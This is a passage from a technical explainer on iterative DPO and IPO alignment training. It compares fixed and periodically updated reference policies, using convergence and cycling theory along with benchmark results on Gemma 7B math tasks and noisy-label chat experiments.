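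Huang and colleagues' evidence from practice is indirect. In ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs on reasoning problems, the penalty towards a fixed reference came to dominate the loss and slowed learning, so its developers reset the reference periodically. DeepSeekMath's developers reset the reference whenever they retrained the reward model. Huang and colleagues also simulated a modified version of their lower-bound problem. With exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps, training converged faster than REINFORCE, which spent a long time on a plateau.

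### Between the two designs

A team can also choose a reference between $\pi_0$ and the newest policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of loops with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1. The reference for the next round is proportional to $\pi_t^\alpha\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha=0$ keeps it at $\pi_0$ and $\alpha=1$ updates it to $\pi_t$. The responses that people compare come from $\pi_t$ with probability $\lambda$ and from a fixed distribution otherwise.

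If the reward were the same in every round, the log-ratio to $\pi_0$ after $T$ rounds would be $(1+\alpha+\dots+\alpha^{T-1})\,r/\eta$, up to a constant. The effective KL coefficient would then be

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha^T},$$

which approaches $(1-\alpha)\eta$ when $\alpha<1$ and equals $\eta/T$ in the limit $\alpha\to1$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of the better response in the two-response example levels off at 0.86, and with $\alpha=0$ it stays at 0.45. A partial update thus weakens the penalty by a fixed factor without removing it.

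Chen and colleagues mainly analyze identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. In place of a reward, IPO uses the probability that a response beats a random draw from the sampling distribution. Let $P$ be the matrix of these pairwise win probabilities and $\mu_t$ the sampling distribution in round $t$. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows $P$ exactly, so there is no voting noise, and the loop becomes

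$$\log\pi_{t+1}=\alpha\log\pi_t+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_0+\frac1\eta P\mu_t+\text{const}.$$

The target now depends on $\mu_t$, and therefore on the previous policy when $\lambda>0$. Under cyclic preferences, this can stop the loop from settling.

Suppose there are three responses, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. The uniform policy is a fixed point if $\pi_0$ and the fixed sampling distribution are uniform. A policy that leans towards A makes C the best reply, then C makes B the best reply, and so on. Linearizing the equation near the uniform policy shows that a small deviation rotates through the three responses, and its size changes each round by a factor of

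$$\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\eta^2}} .$$

If this factor is greater than 1, the policy moves away from the fixed point and keeps oscillating. For convergence, Chen and colleagues prove that the loop settles on a single policy from any starting point if

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\eta}\big\|P-\tfrac12\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big\|_2<1,$$

where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The table applies both results to a cycle in which each winner wins 80% of the time and all the compared responses come from the current policy.

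| α | Cycles if η is below | Proven to settle if η is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| 1 (updated reference) | every η | no η |

With a fixed reference, the loop can still cycle, as it does here at a coefficient of 0.1, but with a fully updated reference it cycles at any coefficient. Drawing half of the responses from the fixed distribution halves the thresholds in the first row. The general-preference version of the theoretical loop avoids this cycling because it solves for a policy that is the best reply to itself, rather than to its predecessor.

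The convergence condition becomes very strict with many responses. If there are 1,000 responses and each one in the better half beats each one in the worse half 73% of the time, with all other pairs even, the condition requires $\eta$ above 58 for a fixed reference. IPO's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty this large would leave the policy almost unchanged. The loop does not cycle in this case, so the bound is stricter than necessary.

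### Convergence under Bradley–Terry

The convergence theorem concerns IPO with arbitrary preferences, so it doesn't directly establish that iterative DPO converges under the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues report that a parallel analysis of DPO leads to the same qualitative conclusions. Under Bradley–Terry, there is a simpler argument. With unlimited comparisons that cover every response, DPO returns the Gibbs policy for the true reward, whatever the sampling distribution. The loop is then

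$$\log\pi_{t+1}=\alpha\log\pi_t+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_0+\frac{r^*}{\eta}+\text{const}.$$

If two runs start from different policies, the difference between their log-probability ratios is multiplied by $\alpha$ every round. For $\alpha<1$, both runs therefore converge to $\pi_0\exp\big(r^*/((1-\alpha)\eta)\big)$, without any condition on $\eta$ or $\lambda$. For $\alpha=1$, the initial difference persists, although both runs keep moving towards the highest reward.

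This argument holds only if votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, coverage is complete, data is unlimited, and optimization is exact. The coverage assumption fails first for a language model. As the policy concentrates, the responses it stops producing disappear from the comparisons, so DPO's loss no longer constrains their probabilities.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a loop with $\alpha=1$ always ends up giving a single response if one response is clearly best. They assume the responses can be ranked so that a higher-ranked one does at least as well against every opponent and strictly better against some, which is true of Bradley–Terry preferences with distinct rewards. For $\alpha<1$, the policy keeps some variety, but the final probability of the top response approaches 1 as $(1-\alpha)\eta$ shrinks. Their lower bound on that probability contains the product $\lambda(1-\lambda)$,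 so it is weak both when all the compared responses come from the current policy and when none do. It therefore doesn't establish their broader claim that more sampling from the current policy always increases concentration.

They call this outcome entropy collapse and treat it as a failure, whereas Huang and colleagues treat the same movement towards the best responses as convergence to the optimum. The disagreement is about the objective. If a mathematics problem has one right answer, a policy that always gives it is ideal. But if the KL penalty is there to preserve variety that the reward doesn't measure, updating the reference policy removes that protection.

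Chen and colleagues ran simulations using human scores of responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they chose a quality at random, such as correctness, and turned the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 118 cyclic preference matrices and 4,924 strongly ordered ones. Over 3,000 rounds of IPO, larger $\alpha$ or smaller $\eta/\lambda$ led to stronger oscillation on average in the cyclic cases and to less variety in the ordered ones. Judging each pair by a different quality makes cycles easier to create, so the 118 cases are weak evidence about how often human preferences are cyclic. The simulations did not train a language model.

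### Measured on language models

The most direct comparison comes from the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues. They trained Gemma 7B for three rounds with each design, and tried three KL coefficients with the updated reference. For the updated loops, the table lists the effective coefficients, $\eta/3$.

| Training | η | Effective coefficient | Grade-school math (GSM8K), % correct | Harder math (MATH), % correct |
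|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Fixed reference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Updated reference | 0.5 | 0.17 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Updated reference | 0.1 | 0.03 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated reference | 0.01 | 0.003 | 81.7 | 50.1 |

At the same nominal coefficient, the updated reference was ahead by 4.0 and 3.2 percentage points. By the end, however, the updated loop has only a third of the fixed loop's penalty, so the two aren't compared at equal strength, and Xiong and colleagues report no fixed-reference run with a smaller coefficient. Penalty strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because the updated loop with $\eta=0.5$ has a stronger effective penalty than the fixed loop and still did better on both benchmarks.

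The fixed-reference loop also ended below the first-round result, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Both designs use $\pi_0$ as the reference in the first round, and the updated loop reached 81.5% and 49.1% after that round. The fixed-reference loop finished three rounds at 79.9% and 48.0%. With exact training, more data should have improved it or left it about the same. Chance could explain part of a drop this small, but DPO from a fixed reference may also have become harder to train as the rounds went on.

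The coefficient also affects the data for later rounds. On grade-school math, $\eta=0.01$ gave the largest gain in the first round and then fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid loss of diversity, which left later rounds with less informative pairs. The share of correct solutions among the samples also rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, leaving fewer wrong solutions to use in pairs. Taking a third of the solutions from the previous round's model raised accuracy on the harder benchmark from 49.5% to 51.2%. Without them, accuracy didn't improve in the third round. Chen and colleagues recommend mixing in older samples to prevent cycling, but here the benefit was probably variety, because a correct answer always beats a wrong one and the preferences contain no cycles.

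Xiong and colleagues also measured how many problems the models solved at least once in $n$ attempts. For $n$ above 16, the trained models did about as well as the starting model. Training made solutions that the starting model could already find more frequent, which fits the aim that Huang and colleagues set for their theory, but it did little for problems that the starting model couldn't solve in many attempts. These results don't support the idea that updating the reference lets a model find answers it could hardly produce before.

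Updating the reference also suits mathematics. The checker is nearly always right, so a weaker penalty exposes the policy to few reward errors. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correct solutions are a small part of the possible responses, so diversity matters less than in chat. They expect a fixed reference to better protect abilities outside the training domain, but they tested only on mathematics.

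The three-round chat experiments by Fu and Xue come closer to the case where reward errors matter. With 10% of the labels reversed, Fu and Xue attribute the third-round drop to errors that accumulate through the updated reference. The formula with the sum of rewards only partly supports this explanation. Labels reversed at random produce independent errors, which partly average out in the sum, so more rounds should make the ranking of responses more reliable.

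The win rate would fall only if errors repeated from round to round. A reward model that always favors long answers would cause such errors, as would DPO training that overshoots in the same direction each time. A fixed-reference run with the same reversed labels and the same effective coefficient would show how much of the drop comes from the moving reference.
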